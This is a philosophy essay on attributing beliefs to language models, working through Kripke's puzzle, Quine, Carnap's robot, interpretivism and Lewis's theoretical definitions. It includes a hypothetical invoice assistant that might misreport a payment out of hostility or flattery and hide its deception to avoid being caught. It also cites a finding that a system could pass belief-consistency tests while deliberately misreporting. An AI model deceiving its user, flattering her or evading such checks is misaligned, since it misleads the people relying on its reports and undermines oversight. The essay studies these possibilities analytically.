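Kripke's puzzle can arise without translation, from a single name in a single language, as Nagasawa (2008) points out in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*. In another of Kripke's examples, a man called Peter learns that Paderewski was a pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Peter then hears of a statesman called Paderewski and, because he thinks that politicians are unmusical, takes him for a different man. The pianist and the statesman were in fact the same man.

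Kripke offered no solution. His main thesis was "that the puzzle is a puzzle", and that any account of belief must deal with it. Laurier objects that the cases are only variants of Quine's problem about Ralph or of Mates's problem about synonyms. He may be right about their origin, but the puzzle still suggests that when a swap seems to turn a true belief report into a false one, the mistake may lie in how we got from the person's words to the report, rather than in the swap itself.

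Kripke also remarks that in one terminology we can easily describe all the relevant facts about Pierre, namely which sentences he accepts, in which language, and how he came to accept them. Graeme Forbes argued in 1994, in an abstract reproduced by the Logic Museum, that the puzzle concerns only the trouble other people have reporting a confused person's beliefs. This seems plausible for Pierre, because nobody doubts that he has beliefs. With a language model, we could know every sentence it accepts and still disagree about whether it has any beliefs to report.

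### What we must know before we can swap

Replacing "the man in the brown hat" with "the man seen at the beach" may change the truth value of "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy". To find out whether it does, we have to know whether Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and whether he believes that the man seen at the beach is one.

Quine's evidence for the second report was that Ralph was ready to say sincerely, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy". We need a further premise to infer what Ralph believes from what he says. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, identifies it as the premise that nobody sincerely denies a sentence while believing what it expresses. Crawford observes that Quine's argument depends on this premise and that Quine gives no reason for it. The premise is easy to grant for a man like Ralph, but it is still an assumption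 about how belief shows in behaviour, and we have to make it before we swap any words.

The same assumption is far less secure for the bookkeeping assistant. It wrote "The invoice was paid" to Dana, and disquotation would let us conclude that it believed this if it was sincere. But to assent sincerely is, roughly, to assent to what one believes, so we would have to know whether the assistant believed the invoice was paid before we could use the principle to find out.

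We can also report the beliefs of creatures that don't speak, but swapping words in those reports will not show where to draw the line between those who believe something and those who do not quite believe it. Quine suggested that we could treat a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's "fearing true" a certain English sentence, much as we might describe a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. He added that where to draw the line is a vague and obscure matter.

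A failed swap can still be informative once we have some way of ascribing beliefs. We learn something about Ralph from Quine's descriptions of Ortcutt because we are already confident that Ralph believes things. Similarly, swapping "Harlow Ltd" for "vendor 88" in Dana's questions could show how the assistant has organised its information about one supplier.

### Learning meaning from assertions

Computer scientists have since built substitution into tests of what a machine can learn. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system that had seen only program code to learn what the programs do. One reply was that code often contains assertions, lines such as `assert x == 3` that check whether two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and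 colleagues asked how much a system could learn from assertions alone.

In their set-up, a context κ is the text to the left and right of a gap, and an expression e has a value in each context where it makes sense. The learner may put questions to an "assertion oracle", an imaginary source of correct answers:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

For example, in the language of whole numbers and "+", the oracle returns 1 for "4" and "2+2" in the context "_ + 4". To succeed, the learner must represent every expression so that a second program, without access to the oracle, can use the representations to compute whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

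They proved that it is possible for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which each expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the target expression when both stand alone, and stores the position of the first match. "4" and "2+2" therefore get the same number, and "5" gets a different one. Comparing two expressions in isolation is enough because context doesn't change their values.

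Their second theorem concerns a family of small Python programs. In each, a function `leq()` returns whether n is less than M. The number n appears in the text of the program, while M is fixed for the whole language, may be infinite, and is unknown to the learner. The learner must work out in which programs `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "same". M might be infinite, but it might also be 1,001, in which case `leq()` is false once n reaches 1,001. Whatever finite set of questions the learner asks, some finite M would have produced the same answers, so no learner can succeed for the whole family.

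The result holds only if the learner must never make an error and does not know M in advance. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there. The proof does not involve belief reports, and the difficulty it describes comes from not knowing M rather than from anyone's confused beliefs. But it shows how much easier learning becomes when two expressions that match in one context match in every context, a condition that Ana's two names do not meet.

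### Early models and opaque sentences

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested these ideas experimentally in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained two networks of about 87 million parameters on equations between logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". One network learned to predict the next symbol, as GPT-2 did, and the other to fill in hidden symbols, as BERT did. They then trained a simple probe to tell from the first network's activations whether two new formulas had the same truth value, and it was right 98.8 per cent of the time. When they changed the rules so that "not true" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of "true" in another, its accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. For the network that filled in hidden symbols, the same simple probe did no better than chance in either language, although a direct test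 showed that this network could evaluate formulas in the original, transparent language.

They also proved that English is not strongly transparent if it has opaque contexts and builds the meanings of sentences from the meanings of their parts. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same meaning in every context, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" would also mean the same, but one can be true while the other is false. This doesn't prove that a learner can't emulate English, because strong transparency is sufficient for emulation but may not be necessary.

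Wu and colleagues tested whether existing models registered the difference, using pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", which can differ in truth value, and "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", which cannot. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large sorted such pairs perfectly. But a probe could do that by detecting the verb "wants", so they joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the description in only one half. The probe then had to detect which half had changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50.

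This is evidence that those two models, both from the late 2010s, did not encode the difference in a form that a simple probe could read. More elaborate probes might have found it, and Wu and colleagues report further experiments in which models could potentially learn the distinction from extra training on meaning. The labels were based on the type of verb, and a pair counted as different if the swap came after a verb such as "wants". A perfect score would therefore have shown some grasp of the grammar of such reports, without showing what GPT-2-XL itself believed about Gagarin.

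Newer models do better on related tasks. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on stories about characters with false beliefs rises with model size in the Olmo2 family. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes tests using passages in which a character believes an object is one colour when it is really another. After a few worked examples, the Qwen2.5 base models could report either colour on request. When the question mentioned neither belief nor reality, they tended to give the real colour.

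### Changing the verb

Wording can still affect how accurately recent models answer questions about belief. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built a benchmark of questions about belief, knowledge and fact, first described in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). In one task, the questions take the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the models they tested answered "no" more often when X was false. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, asking "Do I really believe" instead lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent.

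Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, combined each of 500 true and 500 false statements from the benchmark with 18 expressions, including "think", "am certain", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt". Ten openly available models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, had to answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The right answer was always "yes", because the user had just stated the attitude in question.

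On average, models scored 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones when the verb was "believe". The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain", but for "seriously doubt" it reversed, with accuracy 14 points higher on false statements. The reversal makes sense if the models were judging whether the user was right, since a user who doubts a false statement is right. The five largest models did well with "I am 80% confident that X", but when the stated confidence was 100%, their accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points.

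The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In one case, Gemma 3 12B wrote that Urban II, not Urban III, called the First Crusade and that the Holy Land was not under Buddhist rule, so it answered "no" to a question about what the user supposed. Another model, acting as a judge, classified 43 per cent of a sample of 9,000 answers as fact-checking of this kind. On false statements, 25 per cent of the fact-checking answers were right, compared with 76 per cent of the other answers.

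Such a comparison could mislead if some questions that invited fact-checking were also harder, so Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions too. The table gives average accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | No extra instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
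| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence of instruction made a large difference for every kind of verb, so the models could often do the task but had been answering a different question. An intervention inside the networks gave weaker support for this explanation. Nguyen and Salim reduced each model's attention to the statement, meaning how strongly the statement's words influenced the answer as the model wrote it. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent and barely affected the model's ability to classify the statements as true or false. In the other nine models it had little effect or made results slightly worse.

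The low scores show that models confuse "Is X true?" with "Does the user believe X?". The high scores are harder to interpret, because the question repeats the user's words. A program that answered "yes" whenever the two strings matched would score 100 per cent without understanding "believe" or "doubt". A test of opacity would have to change a name between the statement and the question. For instance, it could tell the model that Lois believes Superman can fly, then ask whether she believes Clark Kent can.

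Even a model that passed that test would only have shown that it could handle reports about Lois. Gemma's answer about the Crusade was also an answer about someone else, the user, so it is a poor guide to whether Gemma itself believed the statement to be false. When a model changes its "no" to "yes" because of an instruction not to check facts, we have no reason to think that any view it has of the Crusade has changed.

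Something can also have beliefs without being able to report beliefs, or report them without having any. A three-year-old can believe that her brother's toy is now in the cupboard even if she cannot yet work out that he will look for it where he left it. A simple database could store "Dana believes that the invoice was paid" beside "The invoice was not paid" and return the right line for each query, but no one would suppose that the database had beliefs about the invoice.

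## Defining meaning and belief by responses

Quine could not explain "synonymous" without relying on a related word, and a failed swap in a belief report is informative only if we already know what the believer believes. To avoid circularity in either case, we need evidence that doesn't consist of claims about meaning or belief. Carnap (1955) argued in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* that a speaker's responses provide such evidence, at least for simple words.

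Carnap was answering Quine. As Carnap understood him, Quine did not object to formal definitions of synonymy in artificial languages, but he doubted that they corresponded to anything clear in ordinary speech and wanted behavioural criteria. Carnap therefore described a procedure that a linguist could carry out in the field.

### Asking Karl about unicorns

Carnap imagines a linguist who knows no German and studies the speech of one man, Karl. The linguist points at things in some region and notes whether Karl will call each one a "Hund". Karl applies the word to some things, says it doesn't apply to others, and won't commit himself about the rest. The things he applies it to are the word's extension for him in that region, and the number of undecided cases shows how vague the word is. Quine accepted this part of Carnap's account.

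Suppose two linguists agree about every object they have shown Karl but write different dictionaries. One translates "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the two translations have the same extension, and nothing Karl says about an actual animal can favour either. In a passage Carnap quotes, Quine says there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about" until someone defines synonymy.

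Carnap replied that the linguists should also ask about possible cases. They can describe to Karl, in German, an animal like a horse but with one horn on its forehead, or show him a picture, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says yes, that supports "horse or unicorn", and if he says no, "horse". They needn't pretend that unicorns exist, because people routinely answer questions about plans, dreams and fairy tales.

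Carnap also imagines a dictionary that swaps two translations, giving "goblin" for "Einhorn" and "unicorn" for "Kobold". None of the four words applies to anything, so comparing their extensions cannot reveal the error, but he doubts that anyone who had learned both languages through everyday use would accept the entries.

Carnap defines the intension of a word for a speaker as the general condition that an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. The word "Q" has the property F as its intension for a speaker, Karl, if he is disposed to apply "Q" to an object if and only if the object has F. To allow for vagueness, Carnap uses two properties, F₁ and F₂. Karl is disposed to say yes to objects with F₁ and no to objects with F₂, and he gives neither answer if an object has neither property. "Mensch" ("human being") has few borderline cases among living animals,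 but Karl may have no answer about a creature halfway between a man and a hawk.

The other terms in Quine's circle can be defined in terms of intension. Two expressions are synonymous for Karl if they have the same intension for him, and a sentence is analytic for him if its intension covers every possible case.

However, Karl's "no" to the horned animal has two possible explanations. Being hornless may be part of what he means by "Pferd", or he may be convinced that no horse could grow a horn, and infer that the animal belongs to another species. Carnap tells the linguist to ask about cases that Karl's beliefs about nature exclude, but the linguist can't tell from a bare "no" whether Karl set those beliefs aside before answering. Carnap says that old chemistry books listed many properties of sulphuric acid without indicating which ones defined it, so we can't tell from them which statements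 were analytic for the chemists who wrote them. Chemists later settled the matter by adopting explicit conventions, but nobody has done this for "belief".

### The robot and its blueprint

Carnap gives two ways to find out whether something has a disposition. To learn whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate from 10 miles per hour, we can drive it and see, or we can examine the engine and calculate what the car would do. The second method was not feasible for people in 1955 because nobody knew enough about the nervous system, so Carnap turned to an imaginary robot with a known blueprint.

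The robot has three inputs. Input A lets it observe an object, input B receives a description, and input C receives a predicate. The investigator always uses C with either A or B, to ask whether the predicate applies to the object or to anything that fits the description. The robot can answer yes or no, or abstain. The investigator starts by showing it objects. Once she has interpreted some of its words, she can use them to write descriptions for B, as long as she leaves out the word she is testing.

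Alternatively, she can calculate the robot's answers from the blueprint and the laws of physics. She might prove that when the robot receives "Q" at C, it says yes if and only if the object at A has the property F₁. Carnap calls this method "more powerful" because it can yield a general answer, whereas a trial yields only one response. It also works for things that can't be placed in front of the robot, such as unicorns.

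The calculation can fail if the object at A would violate a law of physics. Suppose the investigator asks how the robot would respond to liquid iron at 60°F. To predict its movements, she has to assume that its iron cogwheels are solid at that temperature, so her assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows. She can still calculate its response to a card that describes liquid iron at 60°F, because such a card is physically possible.

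Carnap's definition is still behavioural, because the investigator uses the blueprint only to find out how the robot would respond. If a robot built from cogs and one built from valves would give the same answers to every input, every word has the same intension for both. The words also have the same intensions for a machine that looks up each of those answers in a vast table. The philosopher Ned Block later used such a machine as an objection to behavioural definitions of intelligence.

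Language models come close to the case that Carnap had to imagine. Chalmers notes that we can have almost complete knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system. But someone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, would normally calculate its reply to a prompt by running the model, which gives one answer at a time, like driving the car. Carnap's second method was more powerful because it gave a general answer. They would need to understand the network well enough to identify F₁ to get such an answer.

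In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen proposes using a language model as the robot. The prompt contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model outputs whether the individual falls under the concept. Allen treats a predicate's intension as a function from each possible world to the set of things the predicate applies to in that world, and uses the prompted model to compute this function. One could then compare the model's outputs with the facts in a database to see which entries a new definition of, say, "planet" would add or remove.

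Carnap's investigator wants to discover what a word means to the robot, whereas Allen gives the model a meaning to apply. Allen acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the model to capture the concept's meaning. Carnap's procedure was supposed to test this assumption, so Allen's proposal may help people who want to revise a definition, but it cannot show what a word means to the model.

Carnap's test faces a more serious obstacle with "believes". He assumes throughout that F is an observable property, or one we can define by observable properties. This is reasonable for "horse" and "blue", but we cannot show Karl a picture of something that believes an invoice was paid. We could describe the bookkeeping assistant's record and reply, and ask him whether the assistant believed the invoice was paid. But Dana's colleagues had the same facts and gave different answers. In Carnap's terms,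 either the word has different intensions for different colleagues, or its intension is vague in cases like the assistant's.

### From words to believers

We could instead try to define belief by the believer's responses, without asking how people use "believes". Dennett does this with the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. We could predict a chess computer from its physics or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, believes that its queen is under attack, and will respond to the threat. On Dennett's view, something has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as at least somewhat rational, with the beliefs it ought to have given its purposes, information and abilities. This summary comes from a blog post by Wilder, a co-author of the study that inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers to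 16 requests.

Interpretivists turn this method into a definition. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition doesn't mention neurons or consciousness. An interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires together and tests them together against everything the system does, instead of matching beliefs with responses one at a time, as Carnap matched words with objects.

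Suppose Dana takes the intentional stance towards her assistant. It has just read a record that lists the invoice as unpaid, so it ought to believe that the invoice is unpaid. Its purpose is to help her, so it ought to want her to know. She predicts that it will write "The invoice is unpaid", but it writes "The invoice was paid." She now has to change her view of its beliefs, desires or rationality, and she can't tell from the reply which to change.

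The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), asked why a system that behaves like an agent in the situations we have observed should do so in very different ones. Calling the system an agent doesn't answer him if "agent" only means "predictable when treated as an agent". jbkjr replied that we could require the predictions to hold in new situations too, and agreed that we would need further assumptions about the system's mechanism to expect this. An interpretivist can accept both points, because they would treat the mechanism only as evidence of how the system is disposed to behave.

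### What "quasi-" sets aside

Many people object to the word "belief" before the discussion gets this far. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica describes a speaker whose audience rejects "beliefs" for language models, then "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "internal states". The audience interrupts again as the speaker begins to state a result, and the moderator ends the talk.

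In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p. An interpretivist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates the meaning of a new term because, he says, most philosophers don't think that being interpretable in this way is sufficient for belief. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief, and whether the system has a mind at all. An engineer can then say that an assistant quasi-believes an invoice was paid, and predict that it will leave the invoice off the list of outstanding bills.

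On Chalmers's account, even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment and a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that this makes the notion too weak, because even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. He adds that telling a language model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once. He thinks that if one prompt can do this, we are describing a prediction about a particular context, not a psychological state.

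The complaint that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute seems unfair, since Chalmers introduced the term to avoid claims about minds. The villain prompt is a better objection, but it may only show that we have attributed the quasi-beliefs to the wrong thing. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf. After each piece, they asked the model for a probability several times. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after different reasoning still helped to predict one another, though usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning. Some beliefs, or quasi-beliefs, may therefore belong to the model and others to a single conversation.

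However, the prefix "quasi-" doesn't help Dana decide which colleague is right. "It quasi-believed that the invoice was unpaid and quasi-wanted her to think otherwise" still competes with "It quasi-believed that the invoice was paid."

### Four explanations of one reply

The table lists four combinations of belief and desire that would each lead the assistant to tell Dana "The invoice was paid", along with two tests. In the first, Dana tells the assistant to settle every open account. In the second, she says she hopes the invoice is still open, so that she can pay it from this month's budget, and asks again. We assume that the assistant also wants to carry out her instructions unless doing so conflicts with the desire in the table.

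| Explanation | Belief | Desire | "Settle every open account" | Asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The invoice was paid | To inform Dana correctly | Sends nothing | "Paid" |
| Hostile | The invoice is unpaid | To keep the supplier from being paid | Sends nothing | "Paid" |
| Flattering | The invoice is unpaid | To tell Dana what she hopes to hear | Sends the money | "Unpaid" |
| Confused about words | The invoice is unpaid, and "paid" means "entered in the books" | To inform Dana correctly | Sends the money | "Paid" |

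Suppose the assistant sends nothing and again answers "paid". The payment test rules out the flattering and confused assistants, and the repeated question gives a second reason to reject the flattering one. Both results are consistent with the mistaken and hostile assistants, although only the hostile one deceives Dana.

To try to separate the two explanations another way, Dana could point to the word "unpaid" in the record and ask the assistant to look again. A mistaken assistant should correct itself. A hostile one might insist the record is out of date, but it might also apologise if it wants to avoid suspicion more than it wants to hurt the supplier. So if the assistant apologises, we can keep the hostile explanation by adding a desire not to be caught.

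We can always make such adjustments if nothing limits which desires we may ascribe. Let a(x) be whatever the assistant does in response to input x, and suppose that on each input its only desire is to do a(x). This desire fits everything the assistant has done or would do, whatever we say it believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) rule this out by stipulating that an action's value may depend on the state of the world but not on the input. In their medical examples, a diagnosis can be more valuable if the patient is ill, but not just because the notes mention a fever. They acknowledge that this is a choice, because no observation could distinguish an agent whose preferences vary with the symptoms from one whose beliefs do.

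Belief and desire can still compensate for each other under that rule. Suppose a model has to decide whether to bet that a patient is ill. It gains two points if she is and loses one if she isn't, and it is exactly undecided. If it cares only about points, the two sides of the bet balance when

p × 2 = (1 − p) × 1,

where p is its degree of belief that she is ill, so p is 1/3. But if each point it gains when the patient is ill is worth twice as much to it, the equation is

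p × 4 = (1 − p) × 1,

and p is 1/5. The same indecision fits both, so we can work out the model's belief from its choice only if we know what it values.

Smolin and Wilder met this problem when they described the same decision in three ways: as acting when a probability is above a certain level, as weighing missed cases against false alarms, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was described as a bet. This could be an inconsistency or a dislike of gambling, and Smolin and Wilder don't decide which. The strongest models largely treated the three descriptions alike.

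### Quine's two translations

Quine had found the same kind of compensation in language. In his 1960 example, a linguist studies an unknown language whose speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She translates it as "rabbit". A rival translates it as "undetached rabbit part", meaning a part, such as an ear, that is still attached to the rabbit. Anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at undetached rabbit parts.

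The first linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the speakers say yes, she concludes that the word means the whole animal. But she had to ask in their language, and if her rival translates her words for "is the same as" as "belongs to the same animal as", the speakers should say yes on his translation too. By changing other entries to match, he can still agree with her about everything the speakers are disposed to say.

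Carnap's question about the unicorn does not help here, because it depended on describing a possible animal that is a unicorn but not a horse, and we can't describe a rabbit that has no undetached parts.

Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. He meant that there is no further fact about which linguist is right, not that there is a fact we cannot discover. This distinction matters for Dana's assistant. Someone who thinks that a belief is an inner state can say that the assistant is either mistaken or hostile, even if no reply ever reveals which. Someone who defines belief by dispositions to respond cannot say this if both explanations fit all of the assistant's dispositions equally well, because the definition then does not determine what the assistant believes.

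The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the system, even if they predict the same response to every input it could receive. Correcting how the assistant reads records would solve the problem only if the assistant is mistaken. The explanations are therefore unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, Davidson's comparison for rival interpretations, where leaving the choice open might be tolerable.

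### Rationality, charity and simplicity

Interpretivists reply that an interpretation has to do more than fit the behaviour. Davidson, who named the project "radical interpretation" in 1973, held that we can interpret people only if we assume that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. This assumption is called the principle of charity. Without it, we could credit the speakers in Quine's example with any beliefs, however absurd, and "Gavagai" might just as well mean "tree".

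David Lewis replied to Davidson in a 1974 article also called *Radical Interpretation*. Like Carnap, he wrote about a man called Karl. Chalmers quotes Lewis's statement of the problem: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter knows only how people behave, whereas Lewis's knows every physical fact about Karl, including what happens in his brain. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Under his version of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing.

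These requirements exclude a desire to do a(x) on every input, because no plausible history would produce it. They help less in deciding whether the assistant is mistaken or hostile. The assistant read the word "unpaid", so if we are charitable about its beliefs, it believes that the invoice is unpaid, which fits the explanation that it is hostile. Its developers trained it to be helpful, so if we are charitable about its desires, it wants to inform Dana correctly, which fits the explanation that it is mistaken. Accepting both the belief and the desire would make the reply irrational, and we cannot decide which to give up by charity alone.

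Simplicity can help us choose between explanations if we have more cases. If the assistant misreports many suppliers' invoices, but only when the record has a certain layout, one misreading explains all the errors, while hostility explains them only if the assistant has a grudge against every supplier whose records have that layout. If it misreports one supplier's invoices in every layout, hostility looks simpler. People judge one another this way, and it is often good enough. But what counts as simple depends on how we describe the alternatives, and preferring simple explanations does not guarantee that the system is simple.

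Wilder argues that we can't avoid some such standard for language models. Any behaviour is rational given strange enough beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs to a system is useful only if we compare them with what a rational agent would believe in its circumstances. Being predictable isn't enough, since many predictable things have no beliefs. Wilder also cites the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, relative to some assignment of probabilities. We can call those probabilities its beliefs. But to get a single assignment from the agent's choices, we also have to assume that a prize is worth the same to it whatever else happens. The example of the undecided bettor showed what can go wrong without that assumption.

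Yamin and colleagues turned Wilder's standard into two tests of a model's stated beliefs. They gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. If the stated probability is what the model believes, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill, so the diagnosis should add no further information. The diagnoses should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

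They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnosis contained information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. Adding the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, with wide margins of uncertainty, and by 15 per cent for Llama. The diagnoses clearly failed to move in a consistent direction in only one combination, Llama on cases of fever.

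Yamin and colleagues proved that a model that meets both conditions behaves on the tested cases like a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. They add that meeting the conditions is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it. They also note that a sophisticated enough system could pass while deliberately misreporting, so even a perfect score would not rule out a hostile assistant.

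### Whether the constraints are already a theory of mind

Someone who wanted to define belief by behaviour alone could object that applying these constraints requires assumptions about how mental states work, which no list of inputs and outputs contains. We assume that reading a record tends to produce a belief about its contents, that beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, and that training shapes what a system wants.

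An interpretivist can answer that they are norms, not descriptions of psychological mechanisms. On this view, "If you want the bill settled and believe it is open, pay it" states what it would be rational for an agent to do. This works for a perfectly rational agent, but Wilder concedes that nobody fully meets such standards. We can allow for people's lapses because we know how people go wrong. We expect them to forget appointments and to believe what suits them, but not to forget their own names. To make similar allowances for language models, we need empirical knowledge of how they in particular go wrong. Smolin and Wilder warn that models may form and revise beliefs through mechanisms quite unlike ours.

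Lewis accepted the point openly. He held that the constraints on interpreting Karl were our common-sense theory of persons, which describes how beliefs and desires normally relate to one another, to perception and to action. He also thought that our concepts of belief and desire come from this theory.

If he was right, giving the interpreter access to Karl's brain, or to the assistant's activations, does not by itself settle anything. If the theory specifies only which beliefs and desires would make sense of Karl's behaviour, two explanations that fit all his dispositions will also fit every fact about his brain, just as Carnap's robots of cogs and valves used their words with the same intensions. The inner facts can decide between the explanations only if the theory also requires something inside Karl to play the role it assigns to belief.

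## Defining mental terms together by their place in a theory

On Lewis's view, "belief" and "desire" name whatever inner states have the causes and effects that our everyday theory of persons describes. If he was right, two assistants that give the same replies to every question can still differ in what they believe. Lewis had worked out how a theory can define its own terms a few years before he wrote about Karl, the person to be interpreted in his paper "Radical Interpretation".

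### The detective and the three suspects

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates the method with a detective who reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X later met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and when the bomb went off, X fired three shots into the study. The detective never says who X, Y and Z are, so his listeners know only what they can learn about them from the story.

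He could have begun, "There are three people, X, Y and Z, such that ..." and his listeners would have learned just as much. This version is the Ramsey sentence of his story, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested in an essay published in 1931 replacing the new terms of a scientific theory with variables.

Suppose we find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. These three then realise the story, and we must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This conclusion follows from the way the detective introduced the names, so it isn't an extra hypothesis that we adopt for simplicity.

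If the story is true of nobody, "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody. If it is also true of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis thinks we would be inclined to call it false and say that the names are empty, since nobody is *the* person who did what X did. He is more lenient about small errors. If Y went to the attic at 11:37, the story is strictly true of no one, but the names still refer to the three people who come close enough to fitting it.

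### From a theory to definitions

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the method in general form. Let t₁, ..., tₙ be the terms that a theory introduces, and o₁, ..., oₘ the terms we already understood. We can write the whole theory as one long sentence:

T(t₁, ..., tₙ; o₁, ..., oₘ)

Replacing the new terms with variables gives T(x₁, ..., xₙ; o₁, ..., oₘ). Any n things that make this formula true, in the right order, realise the theory. The Ramsey sentence states that there are such things:

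∃x₁ ... ∃xₙ T(x₁, ..., xₙ; o₁, ..., oₘ)

Each new term then gets a definition: tᵢ is the i-th member of the only sequence of n things that realises T. With two new terms, t₁ is the thing y₁ for which there is a y₂ such that

for all x₁ and x₂, T(x₁, x₂; o₁, ..., oₘ) if and only if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂.

In other words, y₁ and y₂ realise the theory, and no other pair does.

The old terms can be any words we understood before the theory, not just words that describe observations. They can include "because" and "it is a law that", which Quine kept out of his extensional language.

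Ramsey had noticed that his sentence implies exactly the same conclusions in the old vocabulary as the original theory. But it doesn't contain the new terms, so it doesn't fix their meaning. Carnap therefore added the conditional that if anything realises T, then t₁, ..., tₙ do. He treated the Ramsey sentence as the theory's factual part and the conditional as analytic.

If several sequences of entities realise a theory, Carnap's conditional lets the new terms name the members of one sequence without determining which. Lewis objected to this and preferred to say that the terms then name nothing. He suggested testing the two views by what people would say if they learned that a theory had two realisations. Still calling the theory true would support Carnap, and calling it false would support Lewis.

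The definitions give the terms intensions as well as extensions, because in any possible case the terms name whatever uniquely realises the theory. "Phlogiston" is therefore meaningful although nothing realises the theory that introduced it. Lewis compares such terms to "the moon of Venus", which names nothing because Venus has no moon. He compares the terms of a theory with several realisations to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two.

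Lewis defines mental terms using a theory made up of platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another. He includes only those that everybody knows and that everybody knows everybody else knows. Because a few may be wrong, he requires only that most be true. Nobody ever proposed this theory to explain human behaviour, and he calls the story that someone did a myth. His working hypothesis is that our mental words still mean what they would mean if the story were true.

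It would be hopeless to introduce a term for each belief, since there are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe. Lewis suggests that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, as temperature in degrees centigrade relates objects to numbers. This also avoids trouble from opaque contexts, at least at this stage. The method requires that we can replace each new term with another name for the same thing without changing whether a sentence is true. The word "belief" can meet this requirement even though the names that follow "believes that" do not.

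### A small theory of the invoice assistant

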